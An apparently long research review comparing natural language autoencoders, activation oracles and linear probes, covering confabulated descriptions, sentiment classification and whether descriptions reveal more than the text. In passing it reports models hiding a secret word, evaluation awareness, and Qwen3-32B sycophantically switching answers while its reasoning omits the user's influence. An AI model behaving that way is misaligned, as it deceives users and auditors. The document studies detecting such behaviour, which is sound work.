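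However, these checks would miss a code made of false statements, because a false statement remains after paraphrase or translation. Dingeto found such codes in a small artificial set-up where templates fixed the true content of every activation. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on some false statements. When Dingeto swapped in a separately trained reconstructor, the share of statements that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23% in the places where the codes occurred. The new reconstructor could still use true statements, so the codes were specific to the pair that had trained together.

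A verbaliser could also copy out the text. The training texts are too long to fit in a description, but the end of a text is enough to reconstruct much of the activation. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on Qwen3-8B. An NLA that received the activations at the same 12 positions reached about 0.8, and its longest verbatim quotation averaged 11.2 tokens. For the standard NLA, which receives one activation, the average was only 2.8. Quoting therefore doesn't fully explain the NLAs' scores, but an FVE of 0.6 is weak evidence that a description contains anything interesting.

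Much of a typical description also contributes little to the reconstruction. The forum post *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming …* subtracted a small penalty for length from the reward. The descriptions became about 40% shorter, and the FVE fell by only 0.015.

### How much of a description is true?

Most of the specific claims in NLA descriptions are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations into separate claims about the text and judge each one. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* that Haiku judged 64% of claims about themes to be true, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA got the subject right but named a chronicle that the text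 never mentions.

There are two likely reasons why descriptions get themes right more often than details. The activation may not contain the details, since Dingeto found that linear probes recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general topic. A wrong detail can also help the reconstructor if it is related to the right one. The name of the wrong chronicle still indicates Korean history, so the reconstructed activation is fairly close to the original. This is mildly encouraging for sentiment, because the overall tone of a review is more like a theme than a detail.

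Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest giving more weight to claims that recur across descriptions. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they also appeared in earlier ones. This is only a rule of thumb, since neighbouring activations have a lot in common and could lead to the same mistake.

They also tried to use the reconstructor to check whether claims were true, by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. But the result for a single claim was too noisy to be much use. Dingeto instead replaced specific claims with false alternatives, and only about 2% of 1,517 replacements noticeably worsened the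 reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

More training does not seem to reduce the rate of false claims, although it should if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. The rate stayed roughly flat in the Claude models and seems to rise in open models. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, the share of true claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reran the training on three open models and found that false or unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as the FVE rose. An index combining the two had a correlation with the FVE of between 0.78 and 0.96.

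### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

Zhang and Turner ran the most direct test of whether a good reconstruction requires a true description. They repeated the warm start, but told Claude to make every statement about the text false. For example, Claude wrote that a Latin American textile craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. They then applied the usual reinforcement learning. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one, although only 0.7% of its claims were true.

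The result can be partly explained by the last word of the text, which Claude nearly always quoted correctly even when it made up the rest. The NLA learned to do the same. When Zhang and Turner trained another NLA on only the last paragraph of Claude's normal descriptions, which is about the final token, its FVE was 0.67. The false statements were also often loosely related to the text, so the reconstructor may have learned what kind of text usually goes with each kind of falsehood. The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a small training set. Even so, an NLA whose claims were almost always false had nearly the same FVE as one whose claims were mostly false. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than either, at 0.61, and made far more true claims.

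Reinforcement learning did remove text that was useless for reconstruction. In another run, every warm-start description ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The NLA dropped the sentence within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. Because it was the same for every activation, it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the text can still help reconstruction.

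Lek and colleagues identify a related weakness in the squared error, which is that a true statement can receive no reward. Imagine four equally likely activations: (1, 0) for strongly positive text, (−1, 0) for strongly negative, (0, 1) for formal and (0, −1) for informal. With no description, a guess of (1, 0) has squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. The description "this text expresses a strong opinion" rules out the last two activations. The same guess now has an error of 0 or 4 with equal probability, which still averages 2, and no other guess of length 1 does better. The description therefore receives no reward, even though it halves the number of possible activations.

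In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy is somewhere between "strongly positive" and "formal", it now helps to know that the text expresses a strong opinion. The table shows the percentage of claims that another language model judged to be contradicted or unsupported by the source text.

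| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard training, rerun | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none released | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA does better on every model, but most of its claims still lack support. These figures may somewhat understate the descriptions' accuracy, because a description can correctly report what the model expects to come next even if nothing in the text so far supports it. The table also understates how useful the descriptions are. Another language model that saw only a description from one of Anthropic's released NLAs could pick the text's real continuation from ten options at least 96.6% of the time.

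### Editing a description to change behaviour

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether descriptions capture information the target model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme.

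The researchers then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two activations, and the researchers subtracted the first from the second to get a steering vector. They added this vector to the target model's activation only at the line break. When they steered strongly enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked about half the time, and some outputs were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

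This is causal evidence that the reconstructor links words to directions the target model uses, but it's weaker evidence that the original description was true. Turner and colleagues' "Love" minus "Hate" vector worked without any description of the model's state. A "mouse" minus "rabbit" vector might also make a model write about mice, whatever it had been planning.

Another of their experiments partly avoids this objection. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, without mentioning odd numbers. Steering with the difference made odd answers much more common, and worked better than steering with a random vector. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt and doesn't seem to replicate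 on the public version of the model.

### A better recipe, and too much training

Bazzani and Mossing tried to make NLAs more useful to auditors, who use them to find out what a model knows or why it behaved as it did. Their baseline NLA for Qwen3-8B described one activation from layer 24. Their improved version has three changes:

- **Multilayer input.** The verbaliser gets the activations of layers 8 to 35 at the chosen token, because some information is easier to read in earlier layers. The reconstructor still has to rebuild only layer 24.
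- **Attention pooling.** The verbaliser also gets a weighted average of the layer-24 activations at all earlier tokens, and learns the weights during training. This helped with working out when a book was written but made little difference elsewhere.
- **Factuality reward.** In a short final phase, Claude Opus 4.8 compares each description with the text and with several continuations written by the target model. It gives a score from 1 to 9, which the researchers add to the reconstruction reward after rescaling it.

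The factuality reward made the descriptions substantially more accurate, though it also made the NLA somewhat less sensitive to injected vectors. When the researchers penalised false claims throughout training, the verbaliser avoided them by becoming vague. For example, one of their texts announces a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The baseline NLA gave a specific but wrong location for the event, Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained with the penalty throughout described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". The final recipe applies the reward for only 50 iterations, after the first 500, which made the descriptions only slightly vaguer.

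Scores on every evaluation improved a lot in the first 100 iterations of training. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at naming a secret word that a model had learned to hide. But they got worse at identifying a book's historical period and at naming a plausible method the model had used to solve a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the period and the method contribute little to reconstruction, so the verbaliser gradually replaces them with details that contribute more, such as the wording of the text. Anyone who wants an NLA for a particular purpose should therefore test it for that purpose at several points in training, and not just pick the version with the highest FVE.

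The compute required is another obstacle, since the verbaliser writes well over a hundred tokens about each activation. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that auditors can skip most activations. They searched transcripts for signs of attacks or concealment and chose which tokens' activations to describe mainly by the tokens' place in the chat format. On three of four datasets, describing activations at 5% of the tokens preserved 95.8% of the success rate from describing all of them. Bazzani and Mossing instead tried averaging neighbouring activations. This helped when the information was spread across a whole passage, as it was when the model was making something up, but it diluted information concentrated at one token.

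### Does identifying an activation explain it?

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Šekrst and Geld argue that good reconstruction can't show that an explanation is correct, however well the training goes. They distinguish between identifying an activation, which means saying enough to pick it out, and characterising it, which means saying what it does in the model's computation. In their example, a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The two words may be enough for the reconstructor. Deleting the part about softening bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the reward only insofar as it changed the reconstructed vector, regardless of whether the claim was true.

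The experiments above support this argument and suggest that the problem is wider, because a description can identify an activation without being true even of the text. Nearly all the false claims in those experiments are about the text, so they belong to the identifying part. Zhang and Turner's second NLA identified its activations well enough to reach an FVE of 0.68 while getting almost everything about the text wrong.

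Still, the argument shows only that a false characterisation can earn as much reward as a true one, not how often this happens. Šekrst and Geld also overstate their case when they conclude that the reconstruction score is "completely insensitive" to characterisation. Elsewhere they accept that characterising words can change the reconstruction, as "penalised" did in the experiment with even numbers.

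There is little direct evidence on how often characterisations are right, because the deletion experiment covered only claims about the text. The closest evidence comes from an evaluation in which Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a mark next to a wrong option. When the model answered wrongly, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether it had caused the mistake. A judge then had to work out the same thing from the NLA's description. The judge's performance improved over the first 100 iterations of the NLA's training and then levelled off, so training on reconstruction added some information about what had influenced the answer. But the judge also saw 48 labelled descriptions from other questions, so it could have learned which wordings tend to go with the mark's influence, even if the descriptions gave the wrong reason or none.

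Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that no such check is available for hidden goals or for a model's suspicion that someone is testing it, which are the cases where NLAs would be most valuable. This seems too pessimistic, because their own proposal is a check that doesn't require knowing the model's goals beforehand. They suggest editing the characterising part of a description, making a steering vector from the edit as in the rhyming experiment, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the characterisation predicts. But a change in behaviour can have several explanations. If steering stops a model from choosing even numbers, the activation may have held a belief about the reward, an instruction or just a tendency to give even answers.

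The critique is stronger for some claims about sentiment than for others. A label or a linear probe can check "This review is negative", because it is a claim about the text. Dingeto found that probes can do such checks well. On Pythia-160M, a probe's scores separated a verbaliser's true claims about selected words from its false ones with an AUC of 0.82, which rose to 0.96 after extra training designed to keep those words readable in the activations. But "The model is disappointed by this film" is a claim about what the activation does, which a probe trained on labelled reviews can't check.

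## Can descriptions name the sentiment of ordinary text as well as a linear probe does?

A verbaliser trained on sentiment questions can probably name the sentiment of a film review about as well as a linear probe can. But no published study seems to have tested a verbaliser, a probe and a text-only reader on the same sentiment examples, so we have to combine experiments that each cover part of the comparison.

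### Yes-or-no questions about one activation

The most direct evidence comes from the activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues. Their training includes yes-or-no questions about sentiment, truth and tense, as well as whether a stated relation between two things holds, whether a text is about a man or a woman, whether one sentence is consistent with another, and whether a text mentions a given name. In one sentiment example, the question "Is this a negative review?" is paired with the text "contains no wit, only labored gags", and the correct answer is yes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 20 phrasings for each task. The researchers balanced the questions so that "yes" and "no" were correct about equally often, so an oracle that always gave the same answer would get about 50%.

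They then tested the oracles on seven datasets that they had kept out of training:

- the language of a text
- the topic of a news story
- whether a sentence is about one person or several
- whether a headline is about Donald Trump
- whether a headline is about Barack Obama
- whether a headline is about China
- whether a historical figure was male

Each dataset supplied 250 texts, and the researchers asked about each text three times in different words. The oracle received only one activation per text, from a token at the end.

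The oracles generalised well to these questions. They also did better than a version trained only on LatentQA's questions about hidden instructions, which the researchers had expected because LatentQA contains no classification tasks. In the rerun on Qwen2.5-7B, scores were roughly 84% to 92%.

However, four of the seven held-out datasets are close to the training tasks. An oracle that has learned to answer "Does this text mention London?" doesn't have to generalise very far to answer "Is this headline about Barack Obama?", and the training data included questions about whether a text describes a man. The other three datasets, on language, news topic and the number of people, are better tests of whether an oracle can answer new kinds of question.

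None of the held-out tasks is about sentiment, so these results don't show how well an oracle would recognise it without training on it. A simple test would be to leave the film reviews out of the training data and then ask the oracle about them.

Classification worked well on activations from the three depths used in training, and also from a third and two thirds of the way through the target model. It was much worse at the first layer and a tenth of the way through. Karvonen and colleagues think this is partly because early layers contain less of the relevant information and partly because the oracle was not trained on activations from them. Training a probe at each depth could separate these explanations.

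### Why untrained models scored near chance

Models with no oracle training scored close to 50% on all the held-out tasks. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that this mostly reflects the format of the prompt rather than a basic inability. The prompt asks about "this text", but a model without oracle training has not learned that a question mark with an unfamiliar vector added to it stands for a text. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had got much better results from such models with prompts that made the task clear.

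In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented people and then asked the models about those facts in ordinary text. The models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts. A near-chance score on yes-or-no questions is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

The choice of trained verbaliser seems to matter little for classification. *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, whose training data include film reviews and tweets labelled by emotion, reports classification and factual questions separately. On classification questions about Qwen3-4B's activations, its own system got a BERTScore of 0.315, an activation oracle 0.319 and LatentQA 0.308, while the untrained methods scored slightly below zero. On factual questions, the trained systems were much further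 apart, at 0.374, 0.158 and 0.349 respectively. However, BERTScore is a poor measure for sentiment. "The review is positive" and "The review is negative" are nearly the same sentence, so a verbaliser could get the sentiment wrong and still score fairly well.

### Descriptions written without a question

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without receiving a question, so it may never mention sentiment even if the activation represents it clearly.

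Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such descriptions contain enough information to classify the original text. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86% over training. They suggest the gain may be small because the chosen activation lacks the information, because the test is noisy, or because the information is hard to put into words even for a perfect verbaliser. The high starting point suggests that most of the ability came from the warm start.

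The 86% isn't a score for sentiment in particular, and without a probe result we can't tell how much of the available information the descriptions leave out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also point out that a language model given the full text would probably do very well on this test, so they use it only to compare NLAs with each other.

They also fine-tuned the NLAs to answer questions, which makes it possible to ask about sentiment directly, but simple changes in a question's wording moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard unprompted descriptions as stronger evidence because a model asked whether a review is negative can guess and be right half the time. A lucky guess is much less likely when an NLA writes "scathing film review" and nobody has mentioned films or reviews.

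### What each method needs

A linear probe needs new labels for every property, whereas a verbaliser accepts any question. This advantage matters most when labels are scarce. In Karvonen and colleagues' data about invented people, often only three to five people share a given attribute, such as a favourite sport, which is too few to train a probe, but one can still ask an oracle about it. The advantage is small for plain positive or negative sentiment because labelled reviews are plentiful. It would be larger for a question like "Does the reviewer like the actors but not the script?", for which few people have collected labels.

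*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that when a probe fails, the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it. A linear probe can use only information that lies along a direction, whereas a verbaliser can in principle combine parts of an activation in more complicated ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this point in favour of NLAs, but acknowledge that the same flexibility lets a verbaliser infer things that the activation doesn't contain. A probe has less room to do this. It also takes far less compute, since it needs only one dot product per activation.

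A verbaliser can also miss information that a probe detects easily. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes probes trained to tell apart the activations of six models, five of which had each learned to hide a different word. The probes were almost perfect in some conditions, and they could still distinguish the models when the text was unrelated to the hidden words. Yet fine-tuned oracles had blind spots for particular words. The probes had an easier task, though, because they only had to choose among six known models and could have used any trace of fine-tuning in the activations, even one unrelated to the word's meaning.

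### The dispute over sycophancy

The best-known disagreement about oracles and probes concerns sycophancy, which means agreeing with users to please them. The disagreement depends on how researchers score an oracle's answers to yes-or-no questions, so it matters for sentiment too.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, found about 200 prompts from Scruples, a dataset of moral dilemmas, on which Qwen3-32B reliably changed its answer if the prompt included a hint about what the user preferred. The model's chain of thought then argued for the new answer without mentioning the user. To test an oracle, they took 10 prompts with the hint and 10 without, gave the oracle activations from various points in each run, and asked it questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?"

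With activations from the model's whole response, the oracle separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.60, while a probe on the same activations reached 0.77. The oracle showed very little signal at most other points. The post's summary gives the oracle's AUC as about 0.55, but in the body that figure is for a different task, predicting whether the model was about to answer A or B. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, lists sycophancy among three tasks on which oracles were at or near chance.

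The probe's 0.77 is less impressive than it looks because Jakkli and colleagues measured it on the probe's own training data, as they acknowledge. A probe with thousands of weights can separate a small set of examples very well even if the labels are random. If the sycophantic runs all argue for B and the others all argue for A, a probe can also separate them by detecting which answer the model is defending, even without detecting sycophancy. The probe could learn from its labelled examples that B was the answer that indicated sycophancy, but the oracle had no such examples.

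Bauer and colleagues replied in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that the poor results were largely due to poor calibration. (Nanda is an author of both papers.) They found that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On their own sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, which is chance, but an AUC of 0.83.

### How accuracy and AUC can disagree

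For example, suppose an oracle answers the question "Is this review positive?" for six reviews. Its score for each review is the log probability of "Yes" minus the log probability of "No", and it answers "Yes" if the score is above 0.

| Review | Score | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.5 | No |
| Positive | −1.0 | No |
| Positive | −2.5 | No |
| Negative | −2.0 | No |
| Negative | −3.0 | No |
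| Negative | −4.0 | No |

The oracle answers "No" every time, so its accuracy is 50%. But in eight of the nine pairs of one positive and one negative review, the positive review has the higher score, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The activations affect the oracle's output, though not enough to change its answer. If we move the cut-off from 0 to −1.5, the oracle gets five of the six reviews right.

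For this reason, Bauer and colleagues recommend AUC for yes-or-no questions. They add that it depends less than accuracy does on how the question is worded. However, AUC somewhat overstates how useful such an oracle is, because getting actual answers from it requires a cut-off, and finding a good one takes some labelled examples. This probably takes far fewer labels than training a probe, since there is only one number to set. Correcting the cut-off for Khan and colleagues' larger Qwen model also required labelled tweets.

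Another remedy, which needs no labels, is to ask both "Is this review positive?" and "Is this review negative?" and compare the two scores. If the oracle leans towards "No" equally on both questions, the lean cancels out. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a similar method. The researchers ask an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment". They ask with the options in both orders and average the score differences, because the oracle may favour whichever option comes last.

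### Does the "No" habit explain the disagreement?

Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUC rather than accuracy. A constant preference for "No" lowers all scores by the same amount without changing their order, so it can't by itself reduce the AUC from 0.83 to 0.60.

The AUC could understate how well the oracle ranks the runs if it was calculated from the oracle's written answers rather than its probabilities. There are then only two possible scores, and most pairs are ties, which count as half. For example, if the oracle says "Yes" to 2 of 10 sycophantic runs and to none of the 10 others, then 20 of the 100 pairs are in the right order and 80 are tied. The AUC is (20 + 40)/100 = 0.60, even if the probabilities rank the runs much better.

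Chance is another possible explanation. With 10 runs of each kind, random scores give AUCs with a standard deviation of √(21/1200), or about 0.13. An AUC of 0.60 is therefore compatible with no ability, but also with a true AUC of nearly 0.83. The difference between 0.60 and the probe's 0.77 could also be due to chance.

The two tasks also differ, though both use Scruples and ask whether sycophancy can be detected from activations recorded while the model was responding. Jakkli and colleagues studied Qwen3-32B, while Bauer and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, which has its own oracle and may be sycophantic in more obvious ways. Bauer and colleagues also recommend giving an oracle activations from at least 20 tokens, and Jakkli and colleagues gave theirs far fewer at many of the points they tested.

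Bauer and colleagues have shown that an accuracy of 50% can hide a strong signal, but they haven't shown that this is what went wrong in the earlier experiment. The oracle's score of 0.83 and the probe's 0.77 come from different examples, so they don't show that the oracle is better. Running both methods on a few hundred of the same responses, with separate training data for the probe, would probably show which is better.

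### Letting the oracle choose from a list

The "No" habit is one example of how an oracle's written answer can hide what it has picked up from the activation. About half of the open-ended answers that Jakkli and colleagues collected were too vague to be useful. A typical one was that the model "is uncertain about its calculations", which is true of almost any maths problem.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured how much a fixed list of answers helps. Each target model had learned to hide one of 20 words. When the oracle wrote its answer freely, some of the probability went to generic words such as "secret" instead of the right word. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the 20 candidate words, accuracy improved on all four oracles and more than doubled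 on one. The equivalent for sentiment is to compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" instead of asking for a description of the tone.

Asking an oracle how confident it is doesn't help show whether its answer is right. In one case, an oracle gave its confidence as 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one. When Torrielli and colleagues instead asked the same question 20 times, the right answer came up 75% of the time and the wrong one 10%. If an oracle describes a review's tone in its own words, agreement between repeated answers is a much better guide than its stated confidence.

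### Oracles trained on the same labels as a probe

Bauer and colleagues also gave an oracle the most favourable conditions by training it on the same task it would be tested on. They took the tasks from *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The tasks are nine questions about a model's chain of thought that are hard to answer by reading it, such as whether the model is being sycophantic, whether it copied its answer from a hint, and whether it is about to stop thinking.

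After this narrow training, the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. Bauer and colleagues report this as a practical observation without going into detail, but it fits what one would expect. If a property lies mostly along one direction, a probe with enough labels already extracts nearly all of it, so a more powerful method can add little. An oracle that needs labels for each task has also lost its main advantage over a probe.

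The probes were not especially strong on these tasks. Ivanova and colleagues tested several kinds of probe, a simple word-frequency classifier, and GPT-5.2 reading the chain of thought. They trained and tuned the methods on one kind of material, then tested them on both that kind and another. On six of the nine tasks, the best method among the probes and the word-frequency classifier did better than GPT-5.2. The word-frequency classifier did well using only the text, so a probe can evidently beat a capable language model on a task without finding anything in the activations that isn't also in the words. In the conference version, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, no method was best on every task, and human reviewers often did no better than chance.

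Ivanova and colleagues also show that models other than oracles can be biased towards one answer. When GPT-5.2 predicted whether a model would stop thinking within the next 100 tokens, it answered yes between 67% and 100% of the time, depending on the prompt and the material, although the right answer was yes only half the time. To penalise this bias, they multiply the share of positive cases a method gets right by the share of negative cases it gets right. Always answering yes scores 1 × 0 = 0, and random guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This score depends on where the cut-off is, so they also report AUC.

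### Putting the pieces together for sentiment

Probes do at least as well on sentiment as small models that read the text. The gap was small on the tweets Khan and colleagues used, but *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) found a larger one with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on two sets of film reviews and a set of texts labelled by emotion. Classifiers trained on the model's activations did much better than the model itself did when asked, and the best one reached 87.68% on the emotion data. However, these classifiers learn to combine activations from many tokens and layers, so they use much more information than an oracle that gets a single activation. The text-only baseline is also weak, because a larger model would probably judge the same texts better.

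No one has compared verbalisers with probes on sentiment. The closest evidence is Bauer and colleagues' finding that an oracle trained on a task can match a linear probe on that task. The standard activation oracle has in effect been trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and most reviews are easier to classify than a chain of thought with hidden motives. The oracle therefore probably wouldn't do much worse than a probe on reviews, if it is scored on its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" rather than on its written answers.

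It is less clear how descriptions and probes compare on other kinds of text. A sentiment probe trained on film reviews might do worse on tweets or customer complaints, and so might an oracle that learned about sentiment from the same reviews. The oracle's training on many other tasks could help it generalise, but nobody seems to have tested this. Bazzani and Mossing come closest with NLAs. They compared how well a blogger's age, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language could be identified from descriptions of the activations and from the text itself, but they did not test sentiment or use a linear probe.

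## Do descriptions tell us more than the text does?

Anyone can tell whether a film review is favourable by reading it, so a verbaliser that answers this correctly may not have told us anything about the target model. Its descriptions are more useful if they contain privileged information, which we couldn't get by reading the text or asking the model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues argue that the tests researchers first used for verbalisers can't show whether the descriptions ever contain such information.

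Their objection goes as follows:

1. The target's activations retain much of the input text.
2. A verbaliser can therefore recover the text, or something close to it, from the activations.
3. The verbaliser is a language model with knowledge of its own, so it can answer the question from the recovered text.
4. If its knowledge matches the target's, as it will when it is a copy, it gives the same answer that it would have given by reading the target's own conclusion.

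### A reader with only the text does as well

Li and colleagues reran six fact tasks from earlier papers, such as naming a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They compared LatentQA's trained decoder and the untrained Patchscopes method with an ordinary copy of the model that received the text and the question but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers across the six tasks.

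| Model | Text only | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

All the readers in each row of the table start from the same model, so the decoder had roughly the same knowledge as the text-only reader. On average, having activations instead of text gave the decoder no advantage, but the results varied by task. With Llama, the decoder was better at naming athletes' sports (84% against 76%) and worse at naming the country a dish comes from (45% against 58%).

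This shows that the tasks don't require privileged information, but it doesn't show where the decoder's answers come from. If the target has already computed "dollar" from "United States", a decoder could read "dollar" directly from the activations. It could also recover "United States" and supply the currency itself. Its score would be the same either way.

### Rebuilding the text and then answering

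The second route, text inversion, is a serious worry only if activations contain enough of the text for it to work. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its layer-15 activations. They then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary Llama that received no activations.

With activations from every token, this two-step procedure averaged 0.64 on the six tasks, the same as the decoder. With a single activation, the rebuilt texts were much less accurate, and the best version averaged about 0.3. Patchscopes averaged 0.38, but it had 32 attempts at each question, one for each layer where the activation could be inserted, and a question counted as correct if any attempt was. With one attempt, from the same layer the inversion model used, it averaged about 0.1.

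So text inversion could account for nearly all of the decoder's success on these tasks, but the experiment doesn't show whether the decoder works this way. Activation oracles are probably more prone to text inversion than most verbalisers, because most of their training examples involve writing out neighbouring text.

### What this means for a film review

In the earlier review, "Dull plot, and I left early", attention has copied information about the dull plot and the early exit to the last token. One verbaliser might read where the target's activation lies along the sentiment direction. Another might recover something like "boring story, walked out" and classify the sentiment of those words itself. Both would answer "negative", so testing them on a thousand more reviews of this kind wouldn't show which method each one used.

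If the target and the verbaliser would interpret a review the same way, a description can't show whose interpretation it reports. Li and colleagues suggest building a test from reviews they would interpret differently. For example, suppose the target classifies the sarcastic review "Great, another two hours of explosions" as positive, while the verbaliser classifies it as negative when given the text. If the verbaliser answers "positive" when given the target's activations instead, it is probably reporting the target's mistake. A copy of the target would tend to make the same mistake, so this test needs a different model as the verbaliser, or a target that researchers have changed by fine-tuning.

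### Facts that are in the weights but not in the prompt

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a target model on PersonaQA, a set of biographies and interviews about invented people with attributes such as a home country and a favourite sport. They then gave the model prompts that contained a person's name but not the attribute. The verbaliser had never seen the biographies, so reconstructing the prompt shouldn't be enough for it to answer a question about the attribute.

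In the first version, the name alone was often enough to guess the attributes, because they fitted the names. The LatentQA decoder named the home country 72% of the time, and a plain model that had no information about these people got 36% from the name alone. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, the decoder's score fell to 3% for countries and was no higher than 8% for any attribute. Patchscopes reached 27% on favourite board games, probably because there are few well-known games and it had 32 attempts. In a third version, the attributes themselves were invented words, and every method scored zero.

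The zeros are the least informative of these results, since a verbaliser can hardly be expected to produce a word it was never trained on. The shuffled version is a fairer test because it uses ordinary words. When the verbaliser was given activations from the model that had learned the shuffled attributes, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, so it was evidently inferring them from the names.

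Activation oracles have had some success with facts of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues report that theirs could recover biographical details that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that weren't in the input text. These oracles had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. They also hadn't learned the facts in their own training, so they couldn't have supplied the details just by recovering the person's name.

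A low score on such facts isn't necessarily the verbaliser's fault, because the activations may not contain them. A model that has just processed a name has no particular reason to have retrieved that person's favourite board game yet. It may look up the fact only when a question calls for it. (Nor are these facts privileged in the strict sense. They are missing from the prompt, but anyone can get them by asking the model.)

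Li and colleagues have some evidence that the target's activations contain little information about people's attributes. In a larger version of the experiment, with 200 people and at most ten possible values for each attribute, they trained a linear probe on those activations. The probe averaged about 25% accuracy on people not in its training data, while random guessing would get at least 10%.

They also fine-tuned the verbaliser on the invented biographies and pointed it at two different targets. The first had learned the same facts. The second was a plain Llama that had never encountered them, so a verbaliser that reported only the target's knowledge should have scored zero. These are the averages over the six attributes:

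| Method | Target knows the facts | Target does not know them |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | 24% | 27% |
| Patchscopes | 35% | 37% |

Both methods did slightly better on the target that lacked the facts. Some of the score must come from guessing, since the verbaliser had learned the short list of possible answers, but the rest presumably comes from the verbaliser recovering the name and supplying the fact itself. The target's knowledge made no visible difference to the score. An auditor who saw only the first column might well have concluded that the decoder was reading facts stored in the target.

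### Keeping the tokens fixed

Another way to test whether a description only reflects the text is to use the same words in two situations where the model's state should differ. Jakkli and colleagues did this in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They wrote 25 problems in two versions, one complete and one missing something essential, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. From the model's responses they picked 54 fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that give no hint of whether anything is missing. They then ran the model on the incomplete problem and forced it to write the same fragment it had written for the complete one.

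The oracle received the activations of each fragment and had to decide whether the model was missing information. It answered yes for 59% of fragments from the complete problems and for 57% of the identical fragments from the incomplete ones. It gave the same answer for both versions of the fragment in 53 of 54 cases, and it correctly named the missing fact at most once.

This result counts against the oracle, but it would count more if we knew that the activations differed in the relevant way. A model partway through a stock phrase may not be representing the gap in the problem, especially if the researchers forced the phrase on it. A probe on these activations could have shown whether they differed, but the post doesn't report one.

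*Building Better Activation Oracles* includes a similar test among its eleven, and the revised oracles did considerably better on it. But passing is also ambiguous, because the activations of identical tokens contain traces of whatever text came before them. An oracle could change its answer just by recovering different earlier words, so fixing the tokens rules out reading those tokens but not text inversion.

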